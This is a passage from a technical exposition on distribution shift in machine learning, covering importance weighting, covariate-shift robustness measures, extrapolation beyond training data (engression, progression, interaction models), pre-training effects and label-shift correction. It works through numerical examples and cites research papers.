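$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, this is the number of cases. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,300, so the 1,000 training cases count as about 770. This rule of thumb treats the losses as unrelated to the weights. It is optimistic here because the patients with the larger weight are also hard to predict. The weighted estimate of the error of "always healthy" is only about as precise as one from 500 labelled deployment patients.

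### When the shift changes the fitted model

Developers also use the weights to fit models, by minimising the weighted loss instead of the ordinary one. Whether this changes the fitted model depends on the model class, the set of functions the learning algorithm can choose from.

Suppose that y = x² exactly, with x between 0 and 1, and that the developer fits a straight line by least squares. No line matches the curve everywhere, so the best line depends on which inputs are most common. If the training inputs are uniform, the best line is x − 1/6. If the deployment inputs have density 2x, which makes large values more common, the best line is 1.2x − 0.3, even though the relationship y = x² is unchanged. The slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, or (1/12)/(1/12) = 1 for the uniform inputs and (1/15)/(1/18) = 1.2 for the deployment inputs. The importance weight is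 2x, and a weighted fit to uniform inputs converges to the line with slope 1.2.

In deployment, the average squared error is 1/180 for the unweighted fit, which has slope 1, and 1/300 for the line with slope 1.2. The unweighted fit also has an error of 1/180 in training, so by Freiesleben and Grote's definition it is perfectly robust to this shift, even with a tolerance of zero, although its deployment error is two-thirds higher than necessary.

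If the developer had fitted a parabola, the weighted and unweighted fits would both have converged to x². Statisticians call a model class well specified if it contains the true relationship and misspecified if it does not. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed weighted fitting in both situations in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He found that in a well-specified model, no choice of weights gives a more precise fit than the ordinary unweighted one as the sample grows.

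Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that covariate shift does not change the target of the fit when the model is well specified. At every input, the true parameter θ* gives an expected log-likelihood at least as high as any other parameter does, so it is also best on average, whatever the distribution of inputs.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, compared the unweighted fit with every possible method, not only with weighted fits. They proved that, with n training cases, its excess loss in deployment is of the order

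$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,(I_q\, I_p^{-1})}{n}$$

and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. I_p and I_q are the Fisher information matrices of the two distributions. The inverse of I_p describes how imprecisely the training data determine the parameters, and I_q describes how much an error in each parameter matters in deployment. In a linear regression with d independent standard normal inputs, the trace is d without a shift, and moving the means of the inputs by a vector α adds ‖α‖². With a single input and a shift of three standard deviations, it rises from 1 to 10, so the developer needs roughly ten times as many training cases.

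When the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer, and Ge and colleagues show that weighting is then the best possible method in some cases they construct. Researchers have found a similar pattern for kernel ridge regression, a flexible method of fitting curves. According to *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), the unweighted version is optimal in the well-specified case if the regularisation is properly chosen and the weights, or their average square, are bounded. In the misspecified case, it does not converge to the best approximation, and *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) cites earlier work in which weighting gave a more accurate approximation.

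Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is becoming the relevant one because large modern models can represent almost any relationship. Their point about representation is plausible, but the basic form of their theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the sample size exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. Large neural networks usually meet neither condition.

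### Exploding weights

The effective sample size can shrink quickly. If a single input is standard normal in training and its mean moves by two standard deviations, the average squared weight is e⁴, or about 55, and 1,000 training cases have an effective sample size of about 18. After a shift of three standard deviations, the average is about 8,100 and the effective sample size is less than one. Unweighted regression needed only ten times the data for the same shift, provided the relationship was linear.

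If the mean stays the same and the variance doubles, the average squared weight is infinite. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, point out that the known guarantees for weighted fitting on finite samples require this average to be finite, which it often isn't in practice.

A common compromise is to raise the importance weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 all weights are 1, and with λ = 1 they are the full importance weights. Values in between shrink extreme weights towards 1, which adds some bias but makes the estimates more stable. In the straight-line example, λ = 1/2 gives a slope of 1.11. The best λ depends on how misspecified the model is, which the developer usually doesn't know.

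Zhang and colleagues fit a linear model for each exponent on a grid from 0 to 1 and average the fits, so they don't have to choose one exponent. They set the proportions using an estimate of the deployment error. They prove that when the model is misspecified, the average does as well, in the limit, as the best possible combination of the fits. When the model is well specified and a penalty on variance grows with the sample size, the average consists almost entirely of fits with exponents close to zero. Both results assume bounded importance weights, so they do not cover the normal distributions above.

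### Many inputs

With many inputs, the weights have to account for changes in all of them, including those irrelevant to the target. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects the excess error in a model where only one input affects the target. In training, all inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In deployment, input j has density 1 + τ_j(2x_j − 1), where τ_j measures how far it has shifted. Each irrelevant input multiplies the leading term of the excess error by 1 + τ_j²/3. For τ_j = 0.9 the factor is 1.27, and ten such inputs make the excess error about eleven times as large. Dropping the weights would not solve the problem in this model, because the relevant input may have shifted too.

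Jiao and colleagues propose first learning a compact representation of the inputs that should keep only what is relevant to the target. They then estimate the weights from this representation and use them to fit a predictor. They tested this method on two synthetic and four real data sets. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in deployment, averaged over ten runs.

| Data set | Representation, weights estimated from it | Representation, weights estimated from all inputs | No representation, weights estimated from all inputs |
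|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (synthetic) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Moon (synthetic) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9 | 67.2 | 37.0 |

Better weights clearly improve results on Moon and Blood, but only slightly elsewhere. The experiments used shrunken weights, while the theorems concern full ones. Jiao and colleagues also note that the Office-Caltech images, which come from four sources, may not satisfy the covariate-shift assumption.

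On Office-Caltech, they compared their method with ordinary training, which makes no adjustment for the shift. With Amazon's product images as the deployment data, their method reached 76.6% and ordinary training 59.2% when both started from scratch. When both started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary training reached 95.8% and their method 85.9%. With pretraining, their method did worse than all ten alternatives on three of the four image sources. Good features from a large data set evidently helped far more than the weights did.

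### Weights in large neural networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights can lose almost all their effect on a neural network as training continues. They trained networks on several tasks with weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but after enough passes through the data most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored part of it.

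Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why this happens when a network can separate the training classes. Roughly, once a network classifies every training case correctly and its loss is close to zero, multiplying that loss by 2 or by 200 has little effect on where training ends up.

Weights also made no difference with the parabola, but in this case because the parabola was the true relationship and needed no correction. A network that fits every training case may still be wrong about new cases, and weighting the training cases can then do little to correct those errors.

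More recent evidence mostly agrees, though some of it is limited. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a small replication with synthetic data and images, in which the influence of the weights again faded during training. Its three experiments on covariate shift showed little difference in test accuracy, and its authors call for more experiments.

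*Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) used ensembles of decision trees to predict students' mathematics scores in a new population whose actual scores were known. None of the weighted models matched the unweighted one. With weights based on all covariates, prediction intervals contained only 38% of the actual scores. Capping extreme weights and compressing the covariates raised this to 72%, and using only the covariates that predict the scores raised it to 89%. The unweighted model's intervals contained more of the scores and were about as wide. This fits the theory, since weighting a flexible model adds variance but has little misspecification to correct.

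In experiments on covariate shift, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) found that training a new model on reweighted data mostly made predictions worse. Using the reweighted data to add correction terms to the existing model worked considerably better.

### Staying uncertain where training data are thin

A weighted model can be very confident about a region of inputs on the basis of a handful of heavily weighted cases. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, develop a more cautious method, which they describe as a game between two players. The first player chooses the probabilities to predict at each input. An adversary then chooses the true P(Y|X) so as to make the loss in deployment as large as possible. The adversary's choice applies in both training and deployment, and it must reproduce certain averages in the training data,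 such as the average age of ill patients. The best strategy for the first player is to predict

$$\hat P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right)$$

where φ contains the quantities whose averages must match and θ the fitted coefficients. The ratio is the inverse of the importance weight, and it acts on the prediction itself instead of on the training loss. Suppose there are two classes and θ·φ favours one of them by 2 on the log-odds scale. Where p(x) equals q(x), the predicted probability is 88%. Where p(x) is a tenth of q(x), it is 55%, and as p(x) approaches zero it approaches 50%.

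This caution comes with a guarantee that, with high probability, the method's average logarithmic loss in deployment is no larger than the average entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions. The developer can calculate that entropy from unlabelled deployment inputs.

However, the predictions may be too uncertain to be useful, especially with many input variables, where they can be close to 50% almost everywhere. Requiring more averages to match limits the adversary's choices. In a synthetic example by Liu and colleagues, adding second- and third-order features reduced the deployment loss from 0.74 to 0.53, on a scale where tossing a coin scores 1.

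Liu and Ziebart show that importance weighting is the least cautious version of the same game, which amounts to assuming that what is learned from the features in training carries over fully to the deployment distribution. They also consider versions between the two extremes. In a test with 100 noisy data points, the loss fell as the method became less cautious, but rose again at full importance weighting.

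### How far the inputs can shift before a conclusion fails

One can also ask how large a covariate shift would have to be to overturn a given result. Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, does this for experiments on public policy. Suppose that a policy has an average effect τ(x) on people with characteristics x, and that its average effect on the participants in an experiment exceeds some threshold t. In another place the effect on each kind of person may be the same but the mix of people different. Spini's measure is the distance to the nearest mix for which the conclusion fails:

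$$\delta^* = \min_q \Big\{ D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;:\; \sum_x q(x)\,\tau(x) \le t \Big\}$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) under q. It is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. In one of Spini's examples, the effect is 1, 2 and 3 for people with high, middle and low incomes, who make up 20%, 20% and 60% of the participants. The average effect is 2.4, and the nearest mix that lowers it to 1.8 has 49% with high incomes, 22% with middle incomes and 29% with low incomes. In general, the nearest mix multiplies each p(x) by a factor proportional to exp(−λτ(x)), with λ just large enough to bring the average effect down to the threshold.

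This is robustness in Freiesleben and Grote's sense, with the domain restricted to covariate shifts. The target is the average effect, the modifier is the mix of people, and the tolerance is the gap between the effect and the threshold. Spini calculates how large the domain can be while the result stays robust, rather than fixing the domain and checking robustness over it. The same calculation works for a model's accuracy. For "always healthy", with a tolerated accuracy loss of 5 points, δ* is about 0.074, which corresponds to 44% of patients having the symptom.

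Spini applies the measure to a lottery that Oregon held in 2008, in which the winners could enrol in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The offer reduced the share of people with out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.8 percentage points, and δ* for the claim that it reduces this share at all is 0.327. To judge whether this is large, Spini calculates how far the eligible population of each American state is from the participants in age, sex, race, education and urban residence. The distance is 0.184 for Texas, 0.360 for California and 1.61 for Vermont. Twenty-four states are closer than 0.327. The census data do not record whether a person smokes, which the experiment uses as a proxy for health. If smoking adds as much distance as the other five variables together, only Oregon, Colorado and Washington stay below 0.327.

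Those counts take the estimate of δ* at face value, but it has a standard error of 0.102, and Spini recommends looking at the lower end of its range. The one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.16, which leaves the same three states even if the missing variable adds nothing. For the number of prescriptions, δ* is only 0.054, less than the 0.127 distance between the participants and Oregon's own eligible population. The measure therefore can't rule out that the policy fails to increase prescriptions there, although most shifts of that size don't move the effect in the worst possible direction.

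### Shifts that no method can handle

Domain adaptation means learning from labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment inputs. Shai Ben-David and co-authors proved that it can be impossible with any realistic amount of data, even when P(Y|X) is fixed and the training distribution covers every deployment input.

Suppose each input consists of the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, which gives about a million possible inputs. Half have label 1 and half have label 0, with no discernible pattern, and all are equally likely in training. In deployment, only inputs with one label occur, but the developer doesn't know which label. P(Y|X) stays fixed, and no importance weight is larger than 2. The change also counts as label shift, because the inputs fully determine the label.

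One of the rules "always 1" and "always 0" is perfect in deployment and the other is always wrong. To find out which rule is right, the developer needs a deployment input that also occurs among the labelled training cases. With 500 labelled training cases and 500 unlabelled deployment inputs, the chance of at least one match is below 24%. Without a match, no algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing. With 40 questions instead of 20, the developer would need about a million cases of each kind to have a good chance of a match.

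The only difficulty is estimating the importance weights. If the developer had the exact weights, a single training case with a weight of 2 would answer the question, because its label is the one that occurs in deployment. Without them, the developer needs an assumption that connects different inputs, such as that people who give nearly the same answers usually have the same label.

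## Inputs outside the training data: why a fixed P(Y|X) is not enough

Suppose that every training input lies between 0 and 1, and that y equals x exactly in all of the training cases. Here are two functions that fit these data perfectly:

$$y = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = x + 5\max(0,\, x-1)$$

The two functions agree up to x = 1 and differ beyond it. At x = 2, the first gives 2 and the second gives 7. More training data would not help, because every new case would also lie between 0 and 1, where both functions are right. To predict y at x = 2, a developer has to assume something about the form of the function, for example that it is a straight line.

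Assuming that P(Y|X) is the same in deployment as in training is not enough to determine which function is the true one, because any of the candidates could hold in both settings. The training data has no inputs above 1, so the developer can't learn from it what the function is there.

Freiesleben and Grote's requirement that P(Y|X) stay fixed may not even restrict anything here. The set 𝒞_p contains the deployment distributions that share the training distribution's P(Y|X). If all deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, the training distribution doesn't determine P(Y|X) for any of them, so any relationship is compatible with it, including one in which y is always −40. All such deployment distributions then belong to 𝒞_p. Since the requirement excludes none of them, it can't be what separates extrapolation from other robustness problems.

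As with the hospital that has no records of children, the requirement is meaningful here only if we know from outside the data that a single mechanism produces y from x for all inputs. Even then, the developer needs some way to infer what happens beyond 1 from what happens below it. Freiesleben and Grote accept that extrapolation works only with a strong inductive bias, meaning that the learning procedure encodes knowledge about how the data arise. They consider it debatable whether deep neural networks can have such a bias, since these networks can fit even random noise perfectly.

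### Measuring a change in P(Y|X) when the inputs don't overlap

The gap also causes trouble for anyone who wants to measure how much P(Y|X) has changed. If f_p and f_q are the functions that give the right answers in training and deployment, the usual measure is their average difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,|f_p(x) - f_q(x)|$$

Suppose deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and y = x there. The measured change is 0 if we extend the training function as a straight line, and 2.5 if we extend it with the kink. Chen and Xia prove that such a measure has no definite value when deployment inputs fall outside the training support, and that error bounds built on it have the same problem.

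Their replacement compares training inputs with different but nearby deployment inputs. It first pairs them by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution of inputs onto the other. (A small extra penalty makes the pairing unique.) Then it compares the targets within each pair:

$$S_{Y|X} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma^*}\big[\,W_1\big(p(Y\mid x),\, q(Y\mid x')\big)\big]$$

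Here γ* is the pairing and W₁ is a distance between two distributions of targets. If each input has only one possible target, W₁ is the difference between the two targets. Both members of a pair come from inputs that occur, so the measure is always defined.

However, this measure can be large even when the function has not changed. In the example, deployment inputs are 1 higher than training inputs on average. If y = x in both training and deployment, the targets are also 1 higher, and the measure is 1. If the kinked function holds in both, the measure is 3.5. The measure combines changes in the function with the effect of changes in the inputs.

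Chen and Xia use it to bound the deployment error of a model h:

$$R_q(h) \le R_p(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_X + L_\ell\, S_{Y|X}$$

S_X is the transport cost between the two input distributions, and the constants L limit how steeply the model and the loss can change. For the model h(x) = x with absolute error, all the constants are 1 and the training error is 0. If the true function is the straight line, the bound is 2 and the actual error is 0. If it is the kinked function, the bound is 4.5 and the actual error is 2.5, so the bound holds in both cases. But estimating S_{Y|X} requires labelled deployment cases, and a developer who has those can measure the deployment error directly. The bound adds a way to divide that error into parts.

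Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a competition to predict enzyme transition temperatures. The data covered 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small network on 60 families and applied it to the other 120, and the estimated bounds mostly lay just above the actual errors. On images of coloured digits, the bound followed the test error closely during training. On photographs and artworks of the same kinds of object, it was much looser but moved in the same direction as the error. In synthetic tests, it was tighter than an earlier bound based on the usual measure.

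They conclude that large shifts in P(Y|X) between enzyme families explain why so many competitors failed. That may be right, but a large S_{Y|X} doesn't establish it, because families with very different inputs would produce a large value even if the same function related X to Y in all of them.

### Where the training data end

So far, "outside" has meant outside the support of the training distribution. Freiesleben and Grote's geometric definition instead uses the region that the training data span, and they list several ways to define that region. It could be the data points alone, their linear hull (the smallest flat space through the origin that contains them), their convex hull (all weighted averages of the points), or some other shape. For a single variable, the convex hull is the interval from the smallest value to the largest. The region could also be a manifold, a possibly curved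 surface on which the data lie, such as a circle in a plane.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used the convex hull of the training inputs as the boundary and concluded, in the title of their paper, that *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. For example, suppose that each input has 100 independent standard normal variables. A new input then lies about 10 units from the centre. It can be inside the hull only if at least one training point reaches at least as far in the same direction. The training points' components in any given direction are standard normal, so that point would have to be about ten standard deviations from the mean. Even with a billion training points, the chance of this is far below one in a million. Nearly every new input is therefore outside the hull, even though it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

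Freiesleben and Grote reply in a note that the convex hull is arguably too narrow. Suppose, for example, that a model receives the time as a point on a clock face, and the training data contain every full hour. Half past three lies between three and four o'clock on the circle but outside the hull, which is the polygon that connects the hours. Few people would call a prediction for half past three extrapolation. The hull is also too wide in some places. The pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph lies inside the hull of the two but looks like neither animal.

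The geometric and the distributional boundary can come apart in both directions:

| | Inside the convex hull | Outside the convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| **Training distribution can produce it** | An 80-year-old, when the records run from 20 to 90 | Nearly any new case with 100 independent normal variables |
| **Training distribution cannot produce it** | A 45-year-old, when the clinic has only treated people under 20 and over 70 | x = 2 in the opening example |

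If 80-year-olds only become more common, every input stays within the hull of the training data. Freiesleben and Grote still count this as extrapolation because it is covariate shift, though the geometric definition they begin with would exclude it.

More data from the same source would eventually settle the 100-variable case but never the 45-year-old's, because whether more data can help depends only on the support, and the 45-year-old lies outside it. How far a given model can safely predict is a separate question, and no single geometric shape marks the limit, because it depends on what is known about the relationship. If a developer knows that the relationship is a straight line without noise, two training points determine it everywhere, but if nothing is known about its form, they don't determine it even between two neighbouring points.

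### What the architecture assumes

Every learning method predicts something at x = 2, so it relies on an assumption even if the developer hasn't considered it. In the opening example, linear regression predicts 2 and a random forest predicts about 1. A random forest averages the outcomes of similar training cases, and these are the same cases for every input beyond the largest training input, so its prediction stays constant there. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) notes that people who model insurance losses and fire risk often deliberately keep predictions constant beyond the training data.

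Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Such a network computes a function made up of finitely many linear pieces. A straight path away from the data eventually crosses the last boundary between pieces, and beyond it the output changes linearly. A ReLU network that has learned ten periods of a sine wave almost perfectly will therefore eventually stop oscillating, and one that has learned y = x² will eventually fall below the parabola.

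The architecture alone guarantees this, but it doesn't determine the slope of the last piece or where that piece begins. For positive inputs, both functions in the opening example are ReLU networks. The kinked one needs only two units, max(0, x) and 5·max(0, x − 1). The architecture rules out the parabola, but the initial weights and the training algorithm determine whether the result is 2 or 7.

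### Noise before the nonlinearity

Most regression models add noise after applying the function, as in Y = f(X) + ε. At x = 1, the training outcomes are then scattered around f(1) and contain no information about f(2). Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, consider the opposite order:

$$Y = g(X + \eta)$$

For example, X might be the dose of a drug a patient takes and X + η the dose the body absorbs. Suppose η is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Patients who take a dose of 1 then absorb between 0 and 2. If g is the straight line, their outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 2. If g is the kinked function, half of their outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and half between 1 and 7. The two functions now make different predictions about the training data, even though no patient took a dose above 1.

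The developer doesn't have to know the distribution of η in advance, only that its median is zero. The median outcome at each dose gives g between 0 and 1. The outcomes at doses of 0 and 1 that lie between g(0) and g(1) then give the distribution of η. Given that distribution, the upper half of the outcomes at a dose of 1 gives g between 1 and 2. The argument requires g to be strictly increasing or decreasing, since otherwise the developer couldn't tell from an outcome how much the patient absorbed. Buriticá and Engelke point out that if the noise is unbounded, the outcomes at a single dose can identify g over its whole range.

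Engression fits a neural network to the whole conditional distribution, because fitting only the average outcome would discard this information. Shen and Meinshausen show that least squares and quantile regression fail to extrapolate under the same assumptions. They report that engression worked on simulated and real data, and infer that this kind of noise is a suitable model for many real problems.

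There are two reasons for caution. First, few training cases provide information about doses near 2. With 1,000 patients whose doses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only two or three absorb more than 1.9. Second, the data can refute the noise assumption but can't confirm it. Results that look like those of the kinked function could also come from noise added to the outcome, if that noise becomes larger and more lopsided as the dose rises. Under that explanation, the training data provide no information about a dose of 2.

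### Combinations that nobody has tried

The same idea can help with interactions. Suppose researchers have tested two drugs at doses up to 1, but never together. The functions y = x₁ + x₂ and y = x₁ + x₂ + 5x₁x₂ agree on all of these data, but when both doses are 1, the first gives 2 and the second gives 7.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, propose the model

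$$Y = \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^{\top} X + h_k(\varepsilon)\big)$$

in which each f_j is the separate effect of one drug and each g_k an interaction. The noise ε again enters before the nonlinear function. In the special case Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where ε has median zero, the typical outcome for a patient on a full dose of the first drug alone is e, or about 2.7. A patient on the same treatment with ε = 1 has an outcome of e², about 7.4, which is also the typical outcome for patients on both drugs. The noise does what the second drug would have done.

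Šola and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, data on single drugs determine the distribution of outcomes for every combination of the tested doses. The main condition is that the interaction part always rises or always falls with ε. Each g_k must also be nonlinear and involve at least two inputs, and no two may involve the same set. The result doesn't hold for the classical models with noise added at the end.

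They report that their method generalised to unseen combinations in tests on synthetic data, drug-combination screens and the tuning of machine learning models, while ordinary neural networks and engression did poorly. However, they do not enforce all the conditions of the theorem in their networks. They usually include only one interaction term, and acknowledge that it is hard to tell from data on single inputs how much this choice matters. They suggest checking performance on a test set, which for drugs would require testing some of the combinations.

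### Extreme inputs and extreme outcomes

Buriticá and Engelke assume that P(Y|X) is the same in training and deployment, and add a separate assumption about what happens at extreme inputs. Their method, progression, puts both variables on a common scale that depends only on how rare a value is. A value exceeded in one case in 1,000 becomes 6.2, and a value exceeded in one case in a million becomes 13.1. If Y is an increasing function of X without noise, each input is as rare as its outcome, so the relationship on the new scale is a straight line with slope 1, however complicated the original function was.

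With noise the relationship is less simple, and they assume that for large inputs x* on the new scale the median outcome approaches

$$\mathrm{median}(Y^* \mid X^* = x^*) \approx a\,x^* + b\,(x^*)^{\beta}$$

with a between −1 and 1 and β at least 0 and below 1. To convert a prediction back into ordinary units, one has to know how rare values beyond the largest observation are. Extreme value theory provides an approximation for this that works for most common distributions. Buriticá and Engelke show that their assumption holds for many models with noise added at the end, typically when the function behaves like a power of x far out and extreme noise is not much more common than extreme values of the function.

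They prove that the relative error of the predicted median shrinks to zero over a range beyond the bulk of the data as the point where extrapolation begins moves further into the tail. In some cases this range has no upper limit. A small relative error can still be a large absolute error when the outcomes are extreme.

The theorem requires inputs without an upper limit, so it doesn't apply to the opening example, whose training distribution stops at 1. The extreme inputs it covers are within the training support but missing from the sample, which is the first of the two situations that Freiesleben and Grote call extrapolation. The guarantee also holds only in the limit. Suppose the true function is y = x + 5·max(0, x − 10) and the largest input observed so far is 8. The data look like a straight line, so it would be natural to predict about 20 at x = 20, but the true value is 70. The theorem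 guarantees improvement only once the sample extends well past the kink at x = 10.

In simulations, Buriticá and Engelke found that progression extrapolated better than random forests and local linear forests. They expect engression to be more effective when its noise model is correct.

### Features that don't affect the answer

None of these assumptions suits photographs well, since we wouldn't expect the probability of the label "cow" to rise steadily with the brightness of a pixel. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that two sets of hidden variables generate each image. The invariant variables c describe what the object is and determine the label. The changing variables s describe things like the camera angle, lighting or background. A new image may have values of s that never occur in training, but its values of c must be covered by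 the training data. The image must also determine both c and s.

Under this model P(Y|X) is fixed automatically, because the image determines c and c determines the label. The hard part is recovering c from an image unlike any in the training data. Kong and colleagues prove that this is possible in two situations.

In the first, s may change every pixel, as a new camera angle does. Then c must have finitely many possible values, and s may not move too far from its training range:

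$$\text{distance of } s \text{ from its training range} \;\le\; \frac{D}{2J}$$

D is the smallest distance, at the edge of the training range, between an image of this object and an image of any other object. J is the most that an image can change per unit of change in the hidden variables. If D is 10 and J is 2, the camera may move up to 2.5 units beyond the training range, because each image then changes by at most 5, which is half of D.

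In the second case, s affects only some of the pixels, and the rest are enough to identify c. s can then move any distance, so a cow is still recognisable on the moon. The condition fails if, for example, damage to an image removes the top stroke of a 7 and leaves something that looks like a 1.

In a synthetic test with two classes, their method was right 69% to 78% of the time when s affected the whole input and 70% to 76% when it affected only part of it. A model trained only on the original data was right 45% to 59% and 52% to 56% of the time, respectively. Each figure comes from only 50 predictions, so its standard error is six or seven percentage points. The method clearly improves on the ordinary model, but it is still far from recovering c reliably.

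Kong and colleagues also used the theory to modify an existing method that adjusts a network to each test image by having it reconstruct the image. They added a step that makes the network's classification more confident. On ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, average accuracy rose from 43.3% to 47.7%. (They report 45.9% for the original method, but its 15 individual results average 43.3%.) The modified method did better on 12 kinds of corruption and worse on defocus, motion and zoom blur. For zoom blur, accuracy fell from 45.9% to 35.4%. Blur affects the whole image, and the theory requires such shifts to be small, but fog also affects the whole image and accuracy rose on it.

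### What pre-training can supply

Developers of image classifiers rarely choose any of these assumptions explicitly. They usually take a network pre-trained on a large, general collection of images and fine-tune it on their own data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) explains why this can help with inputs outside the fine-tuning data but may not help with anything else.

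Their explanation starts from logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each input variable. Suppose that one variable measures darkness and equals 0 in every training photograph because someone took them all in daylight. Changing the weight on darkness then has no effect on the training loss, so training leaves it at its initial value. In general, if the training inputs lie in a flat subspace W and the loss has a minimum, training ends at the weights

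$$\hat w = w^*_{W} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data, and the second is the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to W. The initial weights affect predictions only for inputs outside W, where they determine the part of the prediction that the training data do not. The geometric boundary that matters for this model is therefore the linear hull, and pre-training, which supplies better initial weights, can improve predictions only outside it.

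Large networks are far more complicated, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four altered versions of ImageNet. Two of the shifts introduced nothing new. In one, a colour tint was associated with certain classes in training but not in deployment, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. Of the remaining two, one added tints that never occurred in training and the other turned the images upside down. The researchers measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under a shift exceeds what its original accuracy would predict. Pre-trained models showed almost none on the first two shifts and a great deal on the other two.

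Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural data when they compared 55 pre-trained models with 78 trained only on ImageNet. On sketches of ImageNet objects, some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness, mostly on sketches that looked unlike ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original, the best pre-trained model gained only 1.8 percentage points. But the pre-trained models also gained very little on the ImageNet-V2 images that looked least like the originals, which the simple rule would not predict. The researchers suggest that those images are just harder, and that poor extrapolation wasn't the main problem.

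A model can therefore fail on familiar inputs for reasons that pre-training does not address. In a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier of hair colour learns to rely on gender. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on the whole collection hardly helped with blond men. Fine-tuning it on only 64 pictures worked much better. These pictures showed each woman once with her real hair colour and once with an edited one, so only the hair predicted the label. They included no men, so the pre-trained model had to extrapolate, and it did this better than models trained from scratch.

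Some results appear to be exceptions to this rule. Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work in which pre-training did make language models rely less on misleading correlations, apparently because the models learned more from the few training examples that contradicted them. They consider this a form of extrapolation too. Their own experiments used image classifiers from 2024 or earlier, the largest with a billion parameters, so the results are evidence about that generation of models.

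It is also debatable how much of the benefit is extrapolation. Sketches are outside the fine-tuning data, but the largest model had already learned from two billion captioned images, which almost certainly included many sketches. If so, pre-training supplied the data on sketches that the model needed, and relying on those data assumes that what the model learned from them also holds for the new task.

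## Label shift: P(X|Y) stays fixed while P(Y|X) changes

Label shift usually changes P(Y|X), but the change follows a rule, and one can calculate the new P(Y|X) from the old one. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) = p(y|x)p(x)/p(y) in training, and the same formula with q in place of p holds in deployment. Label shift makes the two sides equal, which gives

$$q(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

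The sign ∝ means that one multiplies each class's old probability by q(y)/p(y) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the symptom example, the share of patients who are ill rises from 10% to 50%. The ratio of new share to old is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the ill and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the healthy. For a patient with the symptom, multiplying the old probabilities of 31% (ill) and 69% (healthy) by these ratios gives 1.54 and 0.38, and after rescaling the probability of illness is 80%. For a patient without the symptom, the probability of illness rises from 2.7% to 20%.

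The best prediction for patients with the symptom therefore changes from "healthy" to "ill". The correction doesn't require refitting the model. It multiplies every patient's odds of illness by 9, so a clinic could instead keep the model's original outputs and predict "ill" whenever they exceed 10% rather than 50%.

The correction can't help with a class that is missing from the training data, since p(y) is then zero. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (October 2026) describes a less obvious version of this problem, in classifiers that first narrow the possible labels to a group of candidates. If the true label is not in the group, the classifier gives it a probability of zero, and multiplying by a ratio can't raise it.

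### Estimating the new label frequencies

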